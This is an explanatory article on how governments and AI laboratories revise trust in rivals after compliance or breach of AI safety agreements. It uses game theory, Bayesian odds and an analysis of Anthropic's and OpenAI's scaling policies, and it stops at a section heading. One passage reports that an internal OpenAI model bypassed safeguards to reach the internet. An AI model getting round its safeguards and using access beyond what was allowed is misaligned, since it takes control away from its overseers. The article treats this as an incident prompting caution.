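# How governments and AI laboratories revise their trust in rivals after compliance or breach of AI safety agreements

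## What trust between rivals means under an AI safety agreement

Trust between rivals under an AI safety agreement is one party's estimate of how likely another is to keep a commitment that it could gain from breaking. The parties are governments and the laboratories that build the most capable AI systems. To reduce the dangers of those systems, they commit to limiting the size of the models they train, testing models before release, reporting accidents and protecting against theft. They also compete with each other for money, staff and military advantage, so each has some reason to cheat and knows that the others do too. News that a rival has kept or broken a commitment ought to change the estimate, but it is hard to decide by how much. Governments have faced the same problem for decades in arms control.

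Suppose two laboratories, A and B, promise each other in December not to begin a training run above an agreed size before the end of June. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. In March an engineer who has left B tells A that B has booked a very large block of computing capacity for April. The promise does not forbid booking. B may be about to break its word, but it may also be preparing for July or need the machines to serve customers. If A decides that B is cheating and starts a run of its own, it may wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping. If A waits and B is cheating, A falls three months behind.

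The case is invented, but laboratories do hold back training runs. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the start of training for its next model until at least January 2027. Anthropic made that decision on its own, however, and not as part of an exchange of promises.

### Trust as a probability

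Party A's trust in its rival B is the probability A assigns to B keeping the agreement when B could gain by breaking it. If B lacks the chips for a forbidden training run, it gives up nothing by complying, so A learns little about what B would do once it has them.

Trust in this sense is narrower than in everyday use. The head of A may detest the head of B and still think B has a nine in ten chance of complying. Trust is also specific to a particular promise. A might reasonably trust B to delay a training run but doubt that B would report an accident. Robbins (2016), in *Sociology Compass*, treats trust this way, as a belief about someone's trustworthiness on a given matter.

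A government or laboratory can cooperate with a rival without trusting it. It might hold back a training run because it fears the resulting model or has run out of money. Much of the earlier work in game theory measured trust by counting cooperative choices. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* that this confuses cooperation with trust, which is only one of its causes.

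One party relies on another when it arranges its affairs so that a breach by the other would hurt it. A laboratory with 95% trust in a rival may still refuse to rely on it if a breach would be ruinous, while one with only 40% trust may rely on a rival because it has no better option. Robbins also distinguishes trust, as a belief, from the decision to take a risk.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

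Outsiders cannot directly observe how much a laboratory's managers trust a rival, so Perret and colleagues propose measuring trust by how little a party checks on its partner. In their evolutionary game theory model, many players meet in pairs over repeated rounds and copy the strategies that earn higher payoffs. Each check on a partner's move lowers a player's payoff. A player using tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then repeat the partner's last move) checks every round. A trusting player starts the same way but tracks how many more times the partner has cooperated than defected. Once that number passes a threshold, the player cooperates by default and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

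With the settings that Perret and colleagues mostly used (fifty rounds, a threshold of three, and a one-in-four chance of checking in each later round), the trusting player checks about 15 times, while a tit-for-tat player checks 50 times. For A and B, the measure would be how often A asks for B's computing logs, and whether it asks less often after a year in which it finds no breach.

How often one party checks another is an imperfect measure of trust, because checking also falls when it becomes expensive. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment in which people monitored less once they had to pay for information. A laboratory might likewise stop inspecting a rival because it trusts the rival or because it has cut its inspection budget.

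*Trust as Monitoring* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason not to let checks lapse altogether, though it applies the same idea to AI users and developers, who are customers and suppliers rather than rivals. In its model, safe systems came into wide use when the penalty for unsafe conduct exceeded the extra cost of safety and users could still afford to check occasionally. When users trusted blindly, developers could drift towards unsafe products.

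### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

How much A's estimate matters depends on what each side stands to gain, which game theorists set out in a payoff table. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The figures are illustrative.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
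| A trains | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by training and 3 by holding back. If B trains, A gets 1 by training and 0 by holding back. Training is better by one point either way. A does better to break its promise even if it is certain that B will keep its own, so trust doesn't change A's best choice in a single round. Both train and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

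The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A trains | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that training while the other side holds back now has a payoff of 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a hurried model is dangerous to the laboratory that builds it. A now prefers to hold back if B holds back and to train if B trains. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone, so A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. If B holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* to A on average, and training is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. A should therefore hold back when *q* is above one half.

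The threshold is the loss from being the only side to hold back (here 1 − 0), divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from complying when the rival also complies (here 3 − 2). Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the threshold falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to a race, so even very imperfect verification could sustain an agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every cognitive task.

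That holds only if A's own system would also endanger A. If A loses ten points in both outcomes where B trains, the gap between mutual restraint and a race grows from 2 to 12, but the threshold stays at one half because A suffers the loss whether or not it trains too. If A also loses ten points when it trains alone, the threshold drops to one in twelve. Katzke and Futerman believe that a state that lost control of its own superintelligence would face a threat to its existence, so their conclusion follows from their premises. A government that fears only its rival's system has no such reason to settle for less trust.

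In the stag hunt, A must also estimate how much B trusts A. B will hold back only if it trusts A enough, so a rival that wants the agreement to work may still break it out of fear. This is one reason to define trust as a probability of compliance rather than a belief about what the rival prefers. According to Wheeler (2008), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defined trust in the second way, as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own side. In terms of the tables, A trusts B in Kydd's sense if A believes that B's payoffs are those of the stag hunt, but A could firmly believe this and still expect a breach.

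Researchers disagree about which payoff table fits the race to build advanced AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to reject that case. Katzke and Futerman think the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, fits better because the winner of a race would face war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political order. Each reading may be right for different parties at different times.

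Trust can also matter outside the stag hunt when the same parties meet repeatedly. A player who cheats in a repeated prisoner's dilemma gives up future cooperation, so the choice to cheat depends partly on what that player expects the other to do later. Perret and colleagues included a strategy that cooperates until its partner stops checking regularly and then defects. With the settings above and the highest temptation their model allows, this strategy earns about 10 points over fifty rounds by their formulas, while two trusting players who keep cooperating earn about 46 each.

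The option of trusting raised cooperation most where the temptation to defect was high. In the stag hunt it added little unless players sometimes defected by mistake. Mistakes changed the result because a player who checks only occasionally misses some of them, while tit-for-tat answers each one with a defection. An AI agreement may lie between the one-round table and the fifty-round game. Laboratories train many models, but a party that expects a decisive lead from the next model has less reason to care about later rounds.

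### Kinds of commitment and who can observe them

A's estimate also depends on what A can see, which varies with the kind of promise.

- A laboratory's own policy is a rule that it sets for itself, such as Anthropic's delay. Its staff can see whether it complies, while rivals have to go by what it publishes and what leaks.
- A joint pledge is a promise that laboratories make to one another. Each knows its own conduct and must infer the rest from product releases, hiring and purchases of computing capacity.
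- A statute binds every laboratory within its reach. A regulator can demand documents or send inspectors if the law gives it the power, and rivals learn what the regulator makes public.
- A voluntary accord with a government is a promise without legal force. The company and any auditor it admits can observe compliance, and the government sees what they pass on.
- An agreement between states binds governments, which must then control their own laboratories. Intelligence agencies can watch from outside, and inspectors can look inside if the parties agree to admit them.

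Some recent commitments let a rival see little. The closest thing to a joint pledge came in September 2026, when the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Such an endorsement names no training run that anyone could check. Later that month six companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for outside auditors, but *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter commentary from AI Central, points out that the accord names no auditors and sets no deadlines.

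Compliance with even a definite promise can be hard to observe. Anthropic continued smaller research runs during its delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and an outsider might struggle to tell these from the first stage of a larger run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a federal statute under which independent assessors would work inside laboratories with the same access as employees. This would help a regulator directly, but it would help a rival only to the extent that the rival learned the findings.

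Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of AI training. They make verification central to it because the parties do not trust each other. Katzke and Futerman expect states to detect the construction of very large data centres with their own surveillance, but it is much harder to know what runs inside them.

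### Type and incentives

When A's trust in B falls, A may have changed its mind about either of two things. One is B's type, the lasting disposition that A cannot see and has to infer from conduct. The other is B's incentives, meaning what B stands to gain or lose by complying this time. Suppose for simplicity that B is either a reliable type, which almost always complies, or an opportunist type, which complies only part of the time. Then A's trust is

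*q* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*

where *t* is the probability that B is the reliable type, *a* is the chance that a reliable rival complies in the present circumstances, and *b* is the chance that an opportunist does. If A learns that B's managers hid an earlier run from their own board, *t* should fall. If A learns that a third laboratory has just overtaken B, *t* can stay where it was, but *b* should fall and perhaps *a* a little as well.

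A change in incentives alone can lead a state that was racing to keep a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend most on the harm from losing control, relative to the value of winning safely. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a race is the only stable outcome when this ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it trusts the other enough to do the same. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A state could pass through all three ranges because its leaders had become more frightened of losing control, even if its character had not changed.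 The model covers a single round and the thresholds vary considerably with its assumptions, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real government.

The philosopher Martin Hollis would have denied that this kind of compliance amounts to trust. He argued, and Wheeler agrees, that a pure egoist can never pass up a profitable chance to exploit others, and that trust requires people who are willing to give up some advantage. The objection matters little for A's decision in March, because A needs to know how likely B is to hold back, whatever B's reasons. It matters more over a longer period, because compliance that rests on incentives lasts only as long as they do, and A can infer little from it about how B would treat a promise with different incentives.

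The same conduct often fits both readings. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A rival could take the pause as a sign of a cautious disposition, or conclude that the incident had made continuing too risky for any company in OpenAI's position.

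A's first task in March, then, is to establish what B promised and whether the booking breaks that promise. A can then ask how much more likely such news would be from an opportunist than from a reliable rival, and use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, to update its estimate of the probability that B is reliable. A needs to correct that estimate for what its checks could have missed and for how checking changes B's behaviour. It next needs to consider B's reasons, how much weight to give the news against B's earlier record, and which of B's other promises the news affects. A is ready to choose between waiting, asking for an inspection and starting a run of its own only after it has taken these steps.

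## Establishing what was promised and whether it was broken

An observer who misreads a promise will misread the conduct that follows it. Suppose laboratories A and B agree not to begin a training run above a certain size before the end of June, and in April B uses its new computing capacity to refine a model it trained last year. If A believes the agreement covers refinement but B believes it covers only new models, A will see a breach while B thinks it has kept its word and may take A's complaint for a pretext. Careful work with probabilities can't correct this problem, because A may be lowering its trust in B over a breach that never happened.

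A can avoid most such mistakes by asking five questions in order:

1. Was the commitment in force? A promise can expire, or a later version can replace it. A has to judge April's conduct by the text that applied in April.
2. Was it conditional? If the agreement frees both sides once a third laboratory exceeds the limit, A needs to find out what that laboratory did.
3. Could B lawfully change it? For a company's own policy, this means under the rules that the company set for amending it. A party that withdraws by the agreed procedure ends its promise without breaking it.
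4. Is the wording clear enough to settle the case? "Training run" may or may not include refinement.
5. Who decides? Without an agreed arbiter, A and B will each rule on their own case.

### What Anthropic promised before February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions on how the company trains and releases its own models, shows why these questions matter. In the original version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. These procedures were organized into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for models capable of more harm. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. The one exception was an "extreme emergency",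 such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote to the rule on amendments weakened this commitment by allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the clause in this broader form to the policy's second version, of October 2024, and conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

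Many readers nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic had given them reason to. When it announced the policy in 2023, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Both descriptions fitted the original text. Anthropic added the wider exception later and left it out of the executive summary of the 2025 version. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the impression that the pledge was binding.

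### The new wording and the dispute over it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. It also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments".

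Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, Anthropic needs to catch up and has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

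Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests could no longer show that some risks were low, but could not show that they were high either, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that some safeguards were beyond the reach of a single company. As an example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model, to be "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy had a further problem, because a company that must pause once a model crosses a threshold has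 a reason not to declare the threshold crossed.

In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Shakeel Hashim accepted that the argument made sense on its own terms but thought "will not" was more accurate than "cannot". Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, told him that a company that stopped training while others went ahead would have no real credibility to talk about risks. That is a reason not to pause, but it doesn't show that a company is unable to pause. If RAND is right, Anthropic has better grounds for saying "cannot" about security, but a company can always stop training. A rival should therefore read the dropped pledge as a choice about which disadvantages to accept.

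### Breach, permitted withdrawal or candid disclosure

The old pledge was in force until the rewrite on 24 February 2026, but by Anthropic's account nothing had yet triggered it. The company had begun using its third level of safeguards in May 2025. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the next threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

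Anthropic had also reserved the right to amend the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The announcement does not mention a board vote, so outsiders have to assume one took place. The 2025 rules also required Anthropic to publish a new text before it took effect and to record the differences in a change log. Anthropic gave the announcement and the new policy the same date, and its log entry refers readers elsewhere for a summary. A strict reader could call this a small procedural lapse.

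Anthropic's change to its policy is better described as a permitted withdrawal than as a breach, because anyone could read in the old text that the company had the power to amend it. The argument for calling it a breach rests on timing. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels, and a promise to stop at a line gives little assurance if the company can cancel it as it nears the line. But that weakness was in the promise from the start. The change was also a candid disclosure, since outsiders learned from it that Anthropic did not intend to pause alone in conditions where many had expected it to.

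A rival should respond differently to each of these readings. If the change was a breach, the rival should lower its estimate that Anthropic is the reliable type. If it was a permitted withdrawal, Anthropic's record of keeping promises in force is intact, but the rival should expect any promise that Anthropic can amend alone to last less long. If it was a disclosure, the rival's estimate was too high all along and should come down, though the rival may trust Anthropic's reports about itself slightly more. The size of the revision depends on what the rival believed before. Williams and Freund worried less than others about the lost pledge, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because they knew of the exception.

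A's trust in B to keep its promises doesn't cover the risk that B will withdraw from one, so A can estimate that risk separately. Suppose A thinks B has a 0.9 chance of keeping any promise that is in force, but only a 0.6 chance of leaving this one in force until June. If B would certainly train once free of the promise, the chance that it holds back is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, just above the threshold of one half in the stag hunt set out earlier. If the 0.6 were 0.5, the chance would fall to 0.45, and A should no longer hold back, even though it still thinks B is highly reliable.

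Anthropic also decides most disputes about its own policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer settled any unintended ambiguity. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but it does not review their results. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important material from the public text. Williams and Freund compare this to a student grading their own homework. An April 2026 revision helps by letting the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, but rivals still have no say.

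### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI also has a competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI said that before adjusting its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

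| Policy | What competitors do | What the laboratory does in response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor brings global catastrophe close | May loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, on the conditions above |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | One passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while acknowledging the risk and seeking regulation |
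| Anthropic, February 2026 | All with highly capable models can show that they contain catastrophic risk | Will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |

The clauses differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can see that a competitor has released a system, though people may argue over whether it is high-risk. Judging whether a competitor is "about to" pass a threshold requires a forecast, perhaps about a model no outsider has seen, so a laboratory looking for an excuse could stretch that clause more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether they qualify for relief. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

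Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also reversed the starting point. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start from strict safeguards and lower them if others fell short, but now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what competitors are doing, because the strict safeguards no longer apply by default. Anthropic expects to often lack the information it needs. A competitor that wants Anthropic to be careful now has to demonstrate its own care in a form that Anthropic can check. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still included the competitor appendix.

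Such clauses can also spread a mistake. If A wrongly concludes that B has dropped its safeguards and relaxes its own, B may have valid grounds to relax its safeguards too. The agreement would then have failed without either party breaching it. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly gives a wrongly accused competitor a chance to object, though only if it can prove what it has been doing.

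### Unclear promises and easy promises

Chayes and Chayes argued in 1993 that most non-compliance with treaties comes from ambiguous terms and an inability to comply. If they are right, a government or laboratory should find out what its rival understood the agreement to require, and what the rival was able to do, before treating a lapse as evidence of bad faith.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy fits this view fairly well. The company reported four shortfalls in 2024 and judged that all of them posed minimal risk:

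- It finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it called the definition of the interval ambiguous.
- It changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests.
- It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned, because its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

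Ambiguity contributed to the late and changed tests, and incapacity explains the missing margin. The omitted techniques look more like ordinary carelessness. However, all four cases come from the company's own account, and a company reviewing itself has reason to prefer innocent explanations.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied to Chayes and Chayes in 1996 that high compliance may only reflect undemanding promises. Anthropic's record also gives their argument some support. After the late tests, the company extended the interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but a clean record in the following year would be partly due to the easier rule. In May 2025, the month it began using its third level of safeguards, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard, arguing that the threats in question did not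 require protection against them.

Some of the promises took considerable effort to keep. To meet the deployment standard for the same level, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate filters to block dangerous content, and it credits the policy with prompting that work. A rival can learn more from that effort than from a round of tests completed on time.

Counting kept promises hides such differences, and two careful graders can disagree about the same company. A grader who gives credit for publishing a safety policy would mark Anthropic the same before and after February 2026, while one who gives credit for a promise to pause would give it a lower mark afterward. Anthropic described its 2025 policy as helping to satisfy the voluntary commitments it made to the White House in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit. A rival also needs to check the new policy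 against those commitments, because Anthropic can amend its own policy but not the promises it made to others.

The useful comparison for A is between what B did and what B would have done without the agreement. If B's engineers were already planning to start their next large training run in September, A learns as little from B's compliance in June as it would if B had lacked the chips.

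## Calculating how far one observation should move trust

How much A should learn from a quarter in which B complies depends on how likely an opportunist would have been to comply in the same circumstances. Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a revised probability. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

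The prior odds are A's odds, before the observation, that B is the reliable type, and the posterior odds are A's odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if B is reliable, divided by its probability if B is an opportunist. A ratio above one raises A's odds, a ratio below one lowers them, and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

### One quarter of compliance and one breach

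Suppose A starts with a probability of 0.6 that B is reliable. In any quarter, a reliable rival complies with probability 0.95, since even a well-meaning laboratory can miscount the computing power it uses or lose track of what a team is doing. An opportunist complies with probability 0.60, because cheating often isn't worth the trouble. Suppose A sees correctly whether B complied, although real checks miss some breaches and report others that never happened.

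| Step | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.583 | 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125 |
| Posterior odds | 1.5 × 1.583 ≈ 2.375 | 1.5 × 0.125 = 0.1875 |
| Posterior probability | 2.375 ÷ 3.375 ≈ 0.70 | 0.1875 ÷ 1.1875 ≈ 0.16 |

The last row converts the odds back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. One act of compliance raises the probability that B is reliable from 0.6 to about 0.70, and one breach lowers it to about 0.16.

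These figures describe B's type. A's trust that B will comply next quarter starts at 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60, or 0.81, by the formula given earlier. It rises to about 0.85 after compliance and falls to about 0.66 after a breach. So A can become fairly sure that B is an opportunist and still expect it to comply about two times in three. In the earlier stag hunt, where A should hold back as long as its trust exceeds one half, this breach would not justify A starting its own training run. If the loss from holding back alone were three times the gain from complying together, the threshold would be 0.75, and the same breach would take A's trust below it.

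Compliance multiplies the odds by about 1.6, while a breach divides them by eight. This difference follows from the probabilities, whether or not A feels betrayed. Both types usually comply, so compliance is weak evidence of B's type, but an opportunist is eight times as likely to breach. The large fall in trust is also much less likely than the small rise, since A expects a breach with probability 0.19 and compliance with probability 0.81. Weighted by those probabilities, the two posteriors average to the prior of 0.6. If A's managers expect next quarter's evidence to raise their trust in B on average, they should therefore raise it now.

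### Where the inputs come from

A can draw its prior from B's record on earlier promises that required a sacrifice to keep, or from the record of similar laboratories if B has none. A must not count the same conduct twice, so if last quarter's compliance went into the prior, A cannot use it again to update.

A can use its own record to help estimate the chance that a reliable rival complies, because it knows how often it lapses without meaning to. Anthropic counted four shortfalls in its first year under its scaling policy, which suggests that a 0.95 chance of compliance each quarter is too high for promises about deadlines and test procedures. The chance that an opportunist complies depends on what B could gain by cheating and how likely A is to catch it, so A should revise that estimate whenever the potential gain changes. A should also write down all its estimates before it learns whether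 B complied, because an analyst who chooses them afterwards can justify almost any reaction.

The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Input changed | Probability that B is reliable after compliance | After a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Prior of 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Prior of 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Reliable rival complies with probability 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
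| Reliable rival complies with probability 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Opportunist complies with probability 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Opportunist complies with probability 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

How far a breach should lower A's trust depends heavily on how often reliable rivals lapse. If they lapse once in a hundred quarters, a breach leaves only a 4% chance that B is reliable, but if they lapse once in ten, it leaves 27%. The chance that B is reliable after compliance hardly changes between the two cases. A will struggle to estimate how often reliable rivals lapse, because honest lapses are rare and A will have few cases to work from.

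Two advisers can also disagree after the same breach without either making a mistake, because they started with different priors. If they begin at 0.3 and 0.9 and agree about everything else, they will end at 0.05 and 0.53. The first will regard the matter as closed, while the second will still think B is slightly more likely than not to be reliable.

The same rule applies to news that isn't a breach, such as the engineer's report in March that B had booked a large block of computing capacity. Suppose a reliable laboratory would make such a booking three times in ten and an opportunist five times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.6, and A's estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.47. If A has no reason to think an opportunist is more likely to make such a booking, the ratio is one and the report should not change A's estimate.

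### Cheap compliance and costly signals

When B lacks the chips for a forbidden run, the likelihood ratio is one, and A's estimate stays at 0.6 after three months of perfect compliance. Compliance is slightly stronger evidence when the promise is merely easy to keep. If an opportunist would comply nine times in ten, compliance raises the estimate only to 0.61.

Compliance is better evidence of trustworthiness when it is harder for an opportunist to imitate. A costly signal is an act that an untrustworthy rival would lose too much by copying, though an honest sender need not lose anything. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) compares two such signals between states. A government ties its hands when it makes breaking its word more damaging to itself, for example with a public pledge that allies would punish it for breaking. An honest government never suffers that punishment.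 A government sinks costs when it takes a loss immediately, whatever it does later, as when it spends money on fortifications.

Honest governments would prefer to make commitments that hurt them only if they break them, but Yoder finds few ways to do this when reassuring a rival. Most of the signals that scholars have proposed for reassurance, such as cutting armed forces, also weaken the sender against third parties. Similarly, a laboratory that stops training shows restraint to one rival but loses ground to every other competitor. Public pledges are easier to make, but the punishment for breaking them may be weak. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for failing to carry out a threat, or did not punish broken assurances at all.

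If a signal requires a sacrifice that honest rivals often can't make, its absence is only weak evidence that a rival is dishonest. Suppose a reliable B would pause all its large training runs with probability 0.30 and an opportunist would do so with probability 0.05. A pause has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises A's estimate that B is reliable from 0.60 to 0.90. The lack of a pause has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, and lowers the estimate only to 0.53.

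### Kydd's reassurance game

B knows that A is watching, so an opportunist may comply now in order to cheat on something bigger later. The numbers so far don't account for this, because they are based on B's behaviour being a fixed habit. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, analysed this problem with game theory and applied the results to Mikhail Gorbachev's approach to the West at the end of the Cold War. His main result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

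In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested a version of Kydd's model on people. Each of two players is either benign or hostile. These types differ slightly from the reliable and opportunist types in the running example, because they describe what a player wants instead of how often it complies. Each player knows its own type but only the probability *t* that the other is benign. The table gives a player's payoff in a single round.

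| Player's type and move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Benign, defects | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile, cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Hostile, defects | 2 | 0 |

A benign player ranks the outcomes as in the stag hunt, and a hostile player ranks them as in the prisoner's dilemma. Both types lose the same amount when the other side exploits them.

If trust is high enough, a benign player in a single round can expect another benign player to cooperate and a hostile one to defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, on average, and defecting is worth *t*, so cooperating is better when *t* is above one half. This threshold is the same as in the earlier stag hunt because each of the benign player's payoffs is simply one point lower here. Kydd calls *t* trust, and in this round it equals the probability that the other side will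 comply.

The full game has two rounds. The second-round payoffs are those in the table, and the first-round payoffs are the same values multiplied by α, the stakes multiplier. If α is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second. For example, two laboratories might first agree to delay a modest training run by a month and later promise not to train a model that could decide the race.

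Suppose that a player who cooperates in the first round convinces the other player that it is benign, and a player who defects convinces the other that it is hostile. Defecting in the first round earns a hostile player α more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Pretending to be benign earns it 2 in the second round if the other player really is benign, or 2*t* on average. The hostile player therefore pretends when α is below 2*t* and defects at once when α is above it.

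A benign player with *t* below one half loses α(1 − 2*t*) on average by cooperating in the first round, because the other player may be hostile. If the other player is benign, it gains 2 points from second-round cooperation, for an average gain of 2*t*. It therefore cooperates in the first round as long as α is below 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*). If *t* is one third, a hostile player defects at once when α is above two thirds, while a benign player keeps cooperating until α reaches 2. Between those two values, a player's first move shows whether it is hostile or benign.

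The players reach one of four equilibria, depending on the stakes and the prior. An equilibrium is "pooling" if both types make the same first move and "separating" if they make different ones.

| Equilibrium | Where it arises | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative pooling | Higher trust, low stakes | Both types cooperate | Benign players cooperate, hostile players defect |
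| Mixed | Low trust, low stakes | Benign players cooperate, hostile players sometimes do | Benign players sometimes cooperate, hostile players defect |
| Separating | Stakes too high for hostile players to pretend, but low enough for benign players to take the risk | Benign players cooperate, hostile players defect | Benign players who have recognised each other cooperate |
| Competitive pooling | Low trust, high stakes | Both types defect | Both types defect |

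The likelihood ratio depends on the equilibrium. Under cooperative pooling, benign and hostile players both cooperate, so the ratio for a cooperative first move is one and A learns nothing about B's type from it. In the mixed equilibrium the ratio is above one, so cooperation is some evidence that B is benign. In the separating equilibrium only benign players cooperate, so cooperation proves that B is benign. Under competitive pooling, the stakes are so high that both types defect, so A learns nothing about B's type from a breach.

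In a fifth equilibrium, everyone always defects, whatever the stakes and the prior. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting it aside because they consider it unrealistic that players who trusted each other enough to cooperate would settle on a worse outcome.

### Whether benign rivals can always reassure each other

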